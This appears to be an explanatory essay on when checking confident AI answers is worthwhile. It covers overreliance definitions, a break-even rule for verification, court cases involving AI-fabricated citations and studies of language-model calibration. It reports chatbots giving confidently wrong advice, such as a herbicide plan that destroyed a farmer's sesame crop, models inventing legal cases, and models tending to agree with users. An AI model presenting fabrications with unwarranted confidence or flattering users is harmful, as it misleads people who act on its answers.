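# When reduced checking of confident AI answers is rational rather than overreliance

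## What counts as overreliance: a bad outcome or a bad policy

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means relying on an AI system more than its abilities warrant, as when a person acts on a wrong answer without checking it. Underreliance means relying on the system too little, as when a person ignores a good answer or redoes work that the system had already done well. Researchers studied both long before chatbots existed, but large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have made them common. These models answer nearly every kind of question in fluent and often confident prose, and people tend to check confident answers less. Checking less is sometimes a clear mistake and sometimes a sensible way to spend limited time. The research literature contains two standards for telling which, and the same act can count as overreliance by one but not the other.

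In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui, China, asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame. He had been using AI for more than a year. 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Wu doubted the advice at first but came to follow it entirely after finding it sound on matters such as when to spray and when to fertilise. On 10 July the chatbot generated a complete plan for spraying the crop from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides. One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which is meant for soybean fields and kills sesame. The day after Wu sprayed, the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, and he lost 150 mu (about ten hectares) of sesame.

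Wu told the reporter that a single line of caution would have saved the crop. The conversation did have a warning in small type at the top that AI output may contain errors and that the user should verify it, but he had never noticed it. He could also have checked the advice by calling 12316, the province's public advice line for farmers, where specialists answer questions about the choice of pesticides. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), which identifies the chatbot as Doubao, mentions this service.

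TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* treats this as clear overreliance and draws a general rule from it: "All material produced by an AI should be verified", including simple answers. Followed literally, the rule would have required Wu to call the advice line about every question he had asked the AI for a year, though he said the answers had been good. A reasonable farmer might not make all those calls, but he might still make one before spraying ten hectares.

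### Checks, confidence and calibration

A check is any step a person takes to find out whether an AI answer is right before acting on it. Examples include opening the cited source, running the code, redoing the sum, and calling an advice line. Checks vary widely in how much time and effort they take and how many errors they catch.

Confidence reaches a reader in three forms. The most common is verbal confidence, the certainty a reader takes from an answer's phrasing, such as "definitely", "I think", or an assertion with no qualification. Wu's plan, as he describes it, was stated without qualification. The small-type notice hardly changed that, because a notice that appears above every answer doesn't help the user tell which ones to doubt.

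Stated confidence is a number or graded label that the model gives with its answer, such as "95% sure" or "high confidence". It looks more exact than wording, but a language model produces the number the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the number isn't guaranteed to match how often the model has been right.

The remaining form is a score that software computes from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. A program can turn those probabilities into a score for the whole answer or use them to mark the doubtful places. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes interfaces that highlight tokens the model gave a low probability. Such a score directly measures how expected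 a word was at that point in the text. This is related to whether the sentence is true but is not the same thing, since a popular misconception may well consist entirely of highly probable words.

Confidence, in whatever form, is useful to a reader only to the extent that it matches accuracy. Calibration is this agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model marks ten answers "90% sure" and nine are right, its confidence and accuracy agree. If only six are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by thirty percentage points, and it is overconfident on those answers. Ten answers are too few to test calibration, though, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets exactly nine of them right only about 39% of the time. It gets all ten right about 35% of the time, and eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Calibration is a property of a long run of answers, so no single answer, including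 Wu's, can show whether a model is calibrated.

Verbal confidence is also ambiguous, because "definitely" has no fixed percentage. One reader may take it to mean 99% and another 85%, so the same wording can be calibrated for one and overconfident for the other.

### Two standards of reliance

Definitions of overreliance usually start with whether the AI's answer was wrong. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say it is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. They add that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if he distrusted the tool and only wanted to save time. Passi and colleagues similarly define appropriate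 reliance in their synthesis as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Under outcome-graded reliance, accepting an answer is appropriate if the answer turns out to be right and overreliance if it turns out to be wrong, while rejecting a right answer is underreliance. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance. Under this standard, accepting is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the human at the task, and rejecting is appropriate if it could be expected to do worse, regardless of how the individual case turns out.

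One of their two objections to grading by outcome is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is in. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result has not chosen the wrong doctor. Calling the choice wrong in hindsight gives the next patient no guidance. Outcome grading gives an odd result in Wu's case. For twelve months he accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked, and each acceptance counts as appropriate as long as the answer was right. On 10 July he did the same thing, but it counts as overreliance because the answer was wrong.

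The other objection is that outcome grading can judge identical cases differently. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower later defaults and the other repays. By the outcome standard, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the applications when she decided.

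The loan example depends on chance, but many questions that people ask chatbots do not. Fomesafen, for example, kills sesame every time. The objection still applies if it is put in terms of what the user can tell apart. A right plan and a wrong plan would have looked much the same to Wu, and it seems unfair to blame him for a difference he could not see. A defender of the outcome standard can fairly reply that Wu could have discovered the difference by making a phone call, whereas the loan officer had nobody to call who knew which borrower would default. The excuse that right and wrong answers look alike is therefore weaker when a check could tell them apart.

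Fok and Weld give an example that doesn't involve checking. Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time on some task and an AI 99.999% of the time, and the person is unsure of the answer in a particular case. She should clearly go with the AI, because in 100,000 such decisions it would make about one mistake, while she would make about 40,000 working alone. Yet the one acceptance that goes wrong is inappropriate under the outcome standard, whereas the strategy standard classes it as appropriate, as nearly everyone would.

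Another example in the same paper shows that people can get a perfect outcome grade and still perform poorly. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let them see at once whether it is right. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise works alone. Avery ends up right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Neither accepts a wrong AI answer or rejects a right one, so their reliance gets the same perfect outcome grade despite the 27-point difference in their accuracy.

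Outcome grading is still the natural way to measure harm. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that Mark Pollard missed a conference because ChatGPT had wrongly told him that he needed no visa for Chile. His loss was real whether or not his trust was reasonable, and measuring the damage from wrong answers requires counting the ones people acted on. Experimenters also count outcomes. One method that Passi and colleagues describe measures the share of correct outputs that users accept and the share of incorrect outputs that they reject. The ideal is 100% on both, which they concede is hard to reach in practice. Strategy grading needs these counts too, because past outcomes are the obvious basis for estimating how often an AI will be right.

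Counting requires each answer to be either right or wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that generated answers are often partly right, and that sometimes nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Wu's plan named four products, and the fault the reports identify was in one of them.

### What the strategy standard leaves out

Strategy grading depends on the word "expected", and Fok and Weld ask what information the expectation should be based on. One basis is the AI's past performance. Another is the details of the case at hand. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually good but fails on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A person may also know which kinds of recommendation to trust, such as a positive result from a cautious system that rarely gives false positives. The AI's explanation can also help if it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and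 Weld don't list the AI's confidence, but it belongs there because a person can also use it to expect more of some answers than of others.

The choice of basis matters a good deal in Wu's case. His evidence was a year of good answers, and the examples he gave were about timing, but the question that ruined him was which chemicals a particular crop tolerates. If success on timing questions is weak evidence of success on questions about chemical tolerance, his expectation was too high even though his experience was real. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do carry their impression of a model from tasks where it succeeds to tasks where it fails.

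A larger gap in the standard is that it leaves out checking. Fok and Weld state the best strategy as relying on whichever party, the human or the AI, is most likely to have the correct answer. Nobody measured how much Wu or the chatbot knew about herbicides, but if the chatbot knew more, accepting its plan was appropriate by their definition, and the advice line is irrelevant. The definition gives this result even though Wu could have taken the chatbot's plan and checked it.

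Fok and Weld observe elsewhere in the paper that an explanation can help by making verification easier, but the definition compares only accuracy. It leaves out the effort of checking and the seriousness of an error, which can mislead in both directions. If an AI is 95% accurate and its user 60%, the definition favours accepting the AI's answer whether a check would take ten seconds or a week, and however serious an error would be. If the user is instead 97% accurate, but only after three hours of work, the definition favours rejecting the AI's answer, even though two percentage points are not worth three hours for most purposes.

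Accepting an answer unchecked was appropriate if it was a better policy than the alternatives, including checking, given what the person could know beforehand and the time and effort a check would take. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs that time and effort. On this reading, overreliance means skipping checks that were worth making. Underreliance includes making checks that weren't, which would never count as a mistake under a rule of verifying everything.

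### The claim and the case against it

To apply the widened standard, a person needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the AI's stated confidence seems to provide that estimate. If answers marked "99% sure" are right 99 times in 100, a reader who accepts one unchecked knows the risk she is taking, and if it proves wrong she has had bad luck. If such answers are right only 80 times in 100, her risk is twenty times larger than she was led to believe. This suggests that skipping a check on a confident answer is an error only when the confidence is miscalibrated.

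The claim that it can be rational to check a calibrated model's confident answers less makes sense only if overreliance means a bad policy rather than a bad outcome. One in ten of a calibrated model's 90% confident answers is wrong, and judging by outcomes would count every unchecked acceptance of those as overreliance, even though the stated confidence was accurate. Judging by policy raises a complication when the model is miscalibrated, because the fault is then in the model's confidence, while overreliance is supposed to be the reader's error. A reader who had no way to learn that the model's "99% sure" answers were right only 80% of the time may have chosen well on the evidence she had and still have been badly served.

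Many researchers on overreliance would resist the claim that skipping checks can be rational, because they see the unchecked use of fluent answers as itself the danger. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models present fabrications in the same assured, human-sounding language as facts, with citations and an orderly structure that resemble an expert's work, so users mistake polish for reliability. Models also tend to agree with the user, which gives users one less reason to check. Passi and colleagues add that long outputs are laborious to evaluate, and that people put off by the work often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Professionals make this mistake too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist. If people skip checks because of signals that have so little to do with accuracy, then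 hardly anyone who skips a check is making a rational decision.

A defender of the claim can accept most of this, since it amounts to saying that verbal confidence is badly miscalibrated and that readers are poor at noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of two harms that are harder to accommodate because neither requires miscalibration. People who stop exercising their own judgement may lose the skill, as when doctors' diagnostic abilities decline, and with it the ability to tell when the system deserves trust. Many institutions may also come to depend on the same system and fail together. Even if every diagnosis came with a perfectly calibrated probability, a doctor who reasonably accepted each one could, after some years, be unable to check the one that needed it.

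## The break-even rule: when a check costs more than it is expected to save

Someone who receives an AI answer can accept it as it stands, or check it first and act on the result. Comparing the average cost of each policy gives a rule for choosing between them.

### Deriving the rule

Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Acting on a right answer causes no loss, so the expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked is *e* × *L*.

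Each check takes *c* in time or money, whether or not the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the check finds and corrects the error with probability *d*, the catch rate. If the check misses the error, the reader still suffers the loss, which adds an expected loss of *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. A check can also lead the reader to discard a right answer, for example because an outdated web page contradicts it. If this happens to right answers with probability *f* and causes a loss of *M*, it adds an expected loss of (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*.

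Checking is the better policy when these three amounts together come to less than *e* × *L*. The errors that the check would miss cost the same under both policies and cancel out, which leaves this condition:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the effort the check takes plus the average damage from false alarms. All of these must be in the same unit, and minutes will do for office work. *L* should be the loss from a missed error minus the loss from fixing a caught one. If an error takes up 70 minutes when it surfaces late and 10 when the reader catches it early, *L* is 60 minutes.

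Many checks rarely flag a right answer as wrong, so *f* can be treated as zero for them. The two sides are then equal when *e* is *c* / (*d* × *L*), the break-even error rate. The reader should check only if the chance of error is higher than this.

Suppose an analyst asks a model for a spreadsheet formula. Testing it on a few rows takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that slips through causes an hour of rework. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or 4.2%. If she spends the two minutes rereading the formula instead, which catches only 20% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 2 / (0.2 × 60), or 16.7%.

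A lawyer who looks up a case that a model has cited might spend five minutes and catch 95% of errors. If a bad citation leads to 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of hearings, corrected filings and lost business, the break-even error rate is 5 / (0.95 × 6,000), or 0.09%. Even an answer that is 99.9% reliable is worth checking, though only just, because a thousand such checks take 5,000 minutes and prevent an average of 5,700 minutes of loss.

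| Check | Cost | Catch rate | Loss from an error | Break-even error rate | Average loss prevented when 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the formula | 2 min | 0.8 | 60 min | 4.2% | 2.4 min |
| Reread the formula | 2 min | 0.2 | 60 min | 16.7% | 0.6 min |
| Look up the citation | 5 min | 0.95 | 6,000 min | 0.09% | 285 min |

In the second row, a worse check makes it reasonable to accept more errors because rereading hardly protects the analyst, so she loses little by skipping it. She should look for a better check instead. How many errors a check catches depends on the kind of check and the kind of error.

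If confidence is calibrated, an answer marked "95% sure" has an *e* of 5%, so it is worth testing in the first case, not worth rereading in the second, and well worth looking up in the third. The confidence level at which checking stops being worthwhile therefore differs from case to case.

The rule can also be applied to the farmer Wu, using invented figures. Suppose a call to the advice line takes 15 minutes and would expose nine errors in ten. If bad advice on when to fertilise loses him the equivalent of two hours' work, the break-even error rate is about 14%. If bad advice on herbicides loses him the equivalent of 200 hours, it is about 0.14%. Whatever the call's true length and detection rate, a loss a hundred times larger makes the break-even error rate a hundred times lower.

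### False alarms and scarce time

False alarms matter most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. If each uncaught error would lose the reader 60 minutes, catching 8 of them saves 480 minutes. But the check also rejects about 50 of the 990 right answers, and if replacing each one takes 20 minutes, the reader loses about 990 minutes. A reader who always acted on the check's result would therefore lose more time than they saved, even if the check itself took no time.

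This is compatible with a result by the statistician I. J. Good, which *Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019) cites. Good's result is that, on average, nobody does worse by gathering free evidence before acting, provided they make the best use of it. Only 8 of the roughly 58 alarms in the example are genuine, so the best use of an alarm would be to ignore it or to treat it as a reason for a second, better check. The formula with *f* gives the loss from a cruder policy, discarding every answer that fails the check.

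The cost *c* can also be larger than the time a check takes. A reader with more answers than she has time to check gives up one check to make another, so *c* includes the benefit of the check she gives up. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people in this position as they read a mixture of human and AI answers. Each simulated user accepts, verifies or discards an answer, choosing the option with the highest expected utility given the user's experience with that kind of source, the stakes of the subject and the effort the user has left. Stakes range from 0.20 for casual explanations to 0.95 for medicine, and users who check an answer judge its accuracy correctly 80% of the time.

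These simulated users verified 34.5% of answers when their effort was limited and 70.2% when it was unlimited. On a measure of regret over high-stakes questions, users who accepted everything scored 0.171 and users with limited effort scored 0.122. Removing the limit lowered the score by about another 0.04. The extra checks therefore reduced regret nearly as much as the first ones did, and whether they were worth making depends entirely on how heavily effort is weighed against regret. Zerhoudi took the settings from earlier surveys and research, and no people took part, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it. The option to discard an answer is a useful addition to the rule, because discarding is better than accepting or checking when a source is wrong often enough.

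### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check prevents a loss only if its result changes what the reader does. Someone who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast gains nothing from a second forecast, however accurate. If the reader won't act on the result, *d*, the probability that a check finds and corrects an error, is zero, and the check isn't worth any time or effort. Decision theorists call the average improvement that evidence brings to a decision the value of information.

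*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark in which this value can be calculated exactly. In each of its 324 scenarios, an AI model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row. The rules specify every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could compute the best choice at each point and compare it with the model's choice.

In one scenario, the model must do three jobs: a small one of type X, one of type Y and a large one of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that is certain to succeed. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. The partner succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it isn't. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X.

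Without knowing the result of the first job, the model should buy the backup for 3.50, because delegating the last job would cost 3.94 on average in failures. If the partner succeeds at the first job, that average cost falls to 3.18, so delegating saves 0.32 compared with buying the backup. If the partner fails, the average cost rises to 5.88, and the model buys the backup as it would have done anyway. Knowing the result therefore helps only after a success, which has a probability of 72%. Its value is 0.72 × 0.32, or about 0.23, which is the most a model should pay for it. The result of the Y job is worth nothing for this decision, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

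In 74 of the scenarios, models could buy a test of either of two partners before work began. Testing neither was the best choice in 32 of them. In one of these, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, which would reduce later costs by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, while the other six models bought it, which raised their expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. In 17 of the 32 scenarios, neither test could have lowered later costs.

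In the 32 scenarios where a test was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times, Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 21 times and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 times, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The seven models together bought 108 unnecessary tests in 224 opportunities (48%), and 61 of those tests had no value. The models made the opposite mistake much less often. In the 42 scenarios where a test was worth its price, they skipped it in 21 of 294 opportunities (7%).

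Chu and Huang's results show that a decision-maker can check too much even with every relevant number available. But they studied AI agents and invented the costs, so their results don't show that people check too much or that 32 in every 74 real checks are wasteful.

Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of their partners' abilities in 24 other scenarios. Most decisions were already right without this help. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five wrong that it had previously got right, while GPT-6 Luna corrected four and got three wrong. Perfectly calibrated confidence would similarly give the user the right value for *e*, but she would still have to weigh it against the effort of checking and the size of the loss.

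### Whose loss counts

So far *L* has been a single loss, but several people may share it. Suppose a bad citation loses people 6,000 minutes in total, of which the lawyer bears 500 and the client, the opposing side and the court bear the rest. If the lawyer counts only her own loss, she breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (0.95 × 500), or about 1.05%, compared with the earlier 0.09%, which counts everyone's loss.

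Between those two rates, the lawyer's interests conflict with everyone else's, even if the model is calibrated. If it is 99.5% sure of a citation, a five-minute check saves her 2.4 minutes on average, so skipping it is rational for her. But the same check saves everyone combined 28.5 minutes on average, so skipping it is wrong for the people it affects.

Courts have seen many such losses, because language models sometimes invent cases and people cite them in filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

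Some of the damage falls on the person who skipped the check, and some on other people. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay the professional regulator $31,150, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings. The judge ordered the lawyer responsible to pay up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs and barred him from representing the plaintiffs, who lost their lawyer as a result.

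In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A prosecutor acts for the public, so the prosecutor bears very little of the possible harm from a bad citation.

A database of court decisions can't show whether the people who filed invented citations had weighed the risk and found it worth taking, or had misjudged *e* because they didn't know that models invent cases. The second explanation may hold for many of them, and it seems especially likely for people representing themselves, who stand to lose their own case.

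Courts have responded by making verification a duty. Under a rule Florida's Supreme Court adopted in 2026, a lawyer who signs a pleading affirms that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). People without a lawyer must give the same assurance or face sanctions (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Connecticut's judges went further by requiring independent verification of all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and a violation can end the case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

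A duty to check, backed by sanctions, shifts some of the loss to others onto the person who decides whether to check. Sanctions alone would have to be steep, because they apply only when somebody notices the error. If half of all invented citations went unnoticed, the penalty for the other half would have to be twice the loss to others for the average penalty to match that loss. A duty can also reduce the total time spent checking. If the lawyer doesn't look up her citations, the opposing lawyer and the judge each have to, so one five-minute check can replace two.

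The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 still accepts that an AI tool designed for legal practice may need less independent verification, particularly when a lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar has repeated this wording, but a commentary in the National Law Review objects to it on the grounds that the main professional risk of AI is false output that sounds plausible.

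The opinion is right in principle, since good experience can lower a reasonable estimate of *e*, but the estimate would have to fall below 0.09%, the rate at which a citation check breaks even. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI tools for legal research. Those tools have probably improved since, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave rates of 0.17% to 0.33%. The comparison is rough because those rates include errors other than bad citations, but it suggests that a lawyer would need a lot of good experience before skipping the lookup made sense.

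Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He told Robert that there are not that many cases and that the numbers are falling: 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, *e* is falling and some checks that were worth making in 2025 will stop being worthwhile. But his count covers only fabrications that a court noticed. Hicks points to errors that are harder to see, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't make. Finding that kind of error takes a careful read. A free lookup shows only whether a case exists, so it doesn't check everything the lawyer's duty covers.

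### Double-checking what one already knows

A lawyer who has good grounds for trusting a citation might object that she already knows it is right, so checking it is pointless. Philosophers have debated a general version of this objection. Friedman describes someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial before leaving, comes back to feel the burner, asks a neighbour to look, and then asks a friend in case the neighbour is unreliable. Each check adds evidence, but the person is checking too much.

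Friedman looks for a fault in the reasoning behind repeated checking, setting aside the complaint that it wastes time. Checking again reopens the question, and on Friedman's account, anyone who is genuinely inquiring into a question is suspending judgement about it. Evidence can justify belief while still leaving it reasonable to suspend judgement, so a single double-check can be perfectly reasonable even for someone who knows the answer. But evidence can become so strong that suspending judgement, which another check requires, is no longer reasonable.

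Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, rejects the claim that inquiry requires suspending judgement. Friedman defends that claim partly on the grounds that it sounds odd for someone to say she knows she bought the tickets but wonders whether she did. Woodard replies that it sounds fine for her to say she knows she bought them but is double-checking to be sure. For Woodard, inquiry requires only some openness to being wrong, which is compatible with keeping the belief. People may check what they know to become certain or more confident, to find out whether they really know it, to strengthen their justification, to make the belief more stable, or to guard against a different source of error.

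The dispute has limited bearing on AI answers, because both philosophers accept that someone with good grounds can reasonably check once. Most philosophers think a person can know something despite some chance of error. Woodard, for example, counts a character who is 90% confident that he packed a bottle of hot sauce as knowing that he did. A 10% chance of error would justify testing the analyst's formula, which breaks even at 4.2%, but not rereading it, which breaks even at 16.7%.

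We can also use the break-even rule to tell when further checking becomes a waste, a question Friedman set aside. An answer that passes a check is less likely to be wrong, so the next check is worth less. Suppose 5% of formulas are wrong. If a formula passes the analyst's test, the chance that it is wrong drops to about 1%. That is below the break-even rate, so she should stop checking it.

If 5% of citations are wrong, a citation that passes the lawyer's lookup still has a 0.26% chance of being wrong. That is above her break-even rate, so a second check is worthwhile, and a citation that passes both has about a 0.01% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the second check costs the same as the first and catches 95% of the errors the first one missed, which is possible only if the two checks work differently. Woodard gives the example of scientists who confirm a structure in blood platelets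 with a second kind of microscope. Friedman notes that looking at the same stove dial again adds very little.

Friedman allows that the point at which checking becomes unreasonable may depend on the stakes, and in the two examples a larger loss justifies one more check. Some philosophers give stakes a bigger role. On interest-relative theories, whether a person knows something depends partly on what matters to her. One test is whether she would act the same way if she assumed the belief were true. Woodard applies it to a man who believes his train leaves from platform A. He would rather check, but if he assumed he was right he wouldn't bother, so on this test he does not know which platform his train leaves from.

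In that example, checking is a smaller inconvenience than boarding the wrong train, but under the break-even rule it is worthwhile only if a mistake is likely enough. If looking at the board takes one minute and boarding the wrong train would delay the man by thirty, he should look only if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%, even if the board is never wrong.

The hardest case is a surgeon who knows that the left kidney is the one to remove but who, it seems, must still check the chart before operating. Woodard takes the example from the philosopher Jessica Brown, who uses it against interest-relative theories, on which knowledge depends partly on the stakes. She argues that the stakes appear to create a duty to check without taking away the surgeon's knowledge. Weatherson, who holds an interest-relative theory, replies in *Inquiry* that it can be reasonable to set aside something one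 knows and inquire into it anyway.

Woodard defends only the weaker claim that people may double-check what they know, but takes seriously the stronger claim that they sometimes must. Woodard raises the possibility that the surgeon's duty to double-check is practical or comes with her role, and has little to do with how good her evidence is. The duty to verify citations fits that description, because a lawyer can have excellent grounds for believing that a case exists and still owe it to her client and the court to look it up.

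## How closely language models' confidence matches their accuracy

The break-even rule depends on the chance that an answer is wrong, which a reader could work out from a calibrated model's confidence. In real models, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty. The gap depends partly on the model and the task, and partly on how researchers measure confidence.

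### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended every four-option question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means completely certain and 25 means a random guess. This works with any model, including commercial ones that output only text.

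Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can measure its confidence without asking the model to state it. On a multiple-choice question, they read the probability the model assigns to each letter. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length, because twenty probabilities of 95% multiply to only 36%. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

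Researchers measure verbal confidence by listing phrases that express certainty or doubt, grouping the answers by phrase, and comparing how often each group is right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Chatbot users see only the text, so they depend on stated and verbal confidence even when the token probabilities are better calibrated.

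### Scoring calibration

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It marks ten answers "90% sure", and eight are right. It marks the other ten "60% sure", and four are right.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

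Here the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points and the groups are equal in size, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)² over all answers, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 20 answers is 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36 = 4.5, so the score is 4.5 / 20 = 0.225. Lower is better for both scores.

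A model can have a calibration error of zero even if its confidence doesn't help the reader pick out the doubtful answers. If 12 of 20 answers are right, for example, a model that marked every answer "60% sure" would have no calibration error. But it would lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

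| Confidence on the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (as the model gave it) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% (the observed accuracy) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last row shows recalibration, which replaces each of the model's confidence levels with the accuracy observed at that level. This removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score, but it leaves discrimination unchanged because the answers stay in the same order. The uninformative model in the middle row has the worst Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

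Calibration error also depends on technical choices, such as how answers are grouped and how token probabilities are turned into a confidence. Small differences between studies therefore mean little. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that one such choice in their own software changed the error by an average of 0.149, as much as the whole error in the example above.

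### From 2023 to 2026

Early chatbots were often wrong when they expressed certainty. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2, on 284 multiple-choice questions (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). They used 49 versions of the instructions, many of which told the model to express its certainty. Answers with expressions of certainty, such as "I'm confident", were wrong 47% of the time on average, compared with 68% for hedged answers and an expected 75% for random guesses. Answers that sounded certain were therefore more accurate than hedged ones, but only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Without instructions to express certainty or explain their reasoning, the models expressed certainty or hedged in only about 5% of answers.

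Later models do better when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number, but how much better varies widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter were precise calculations, a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books, and a quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, spending up to a minute on each.

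| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with the average accuracy stated on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
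| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 Standard to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested. The direction of the error also varied between models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

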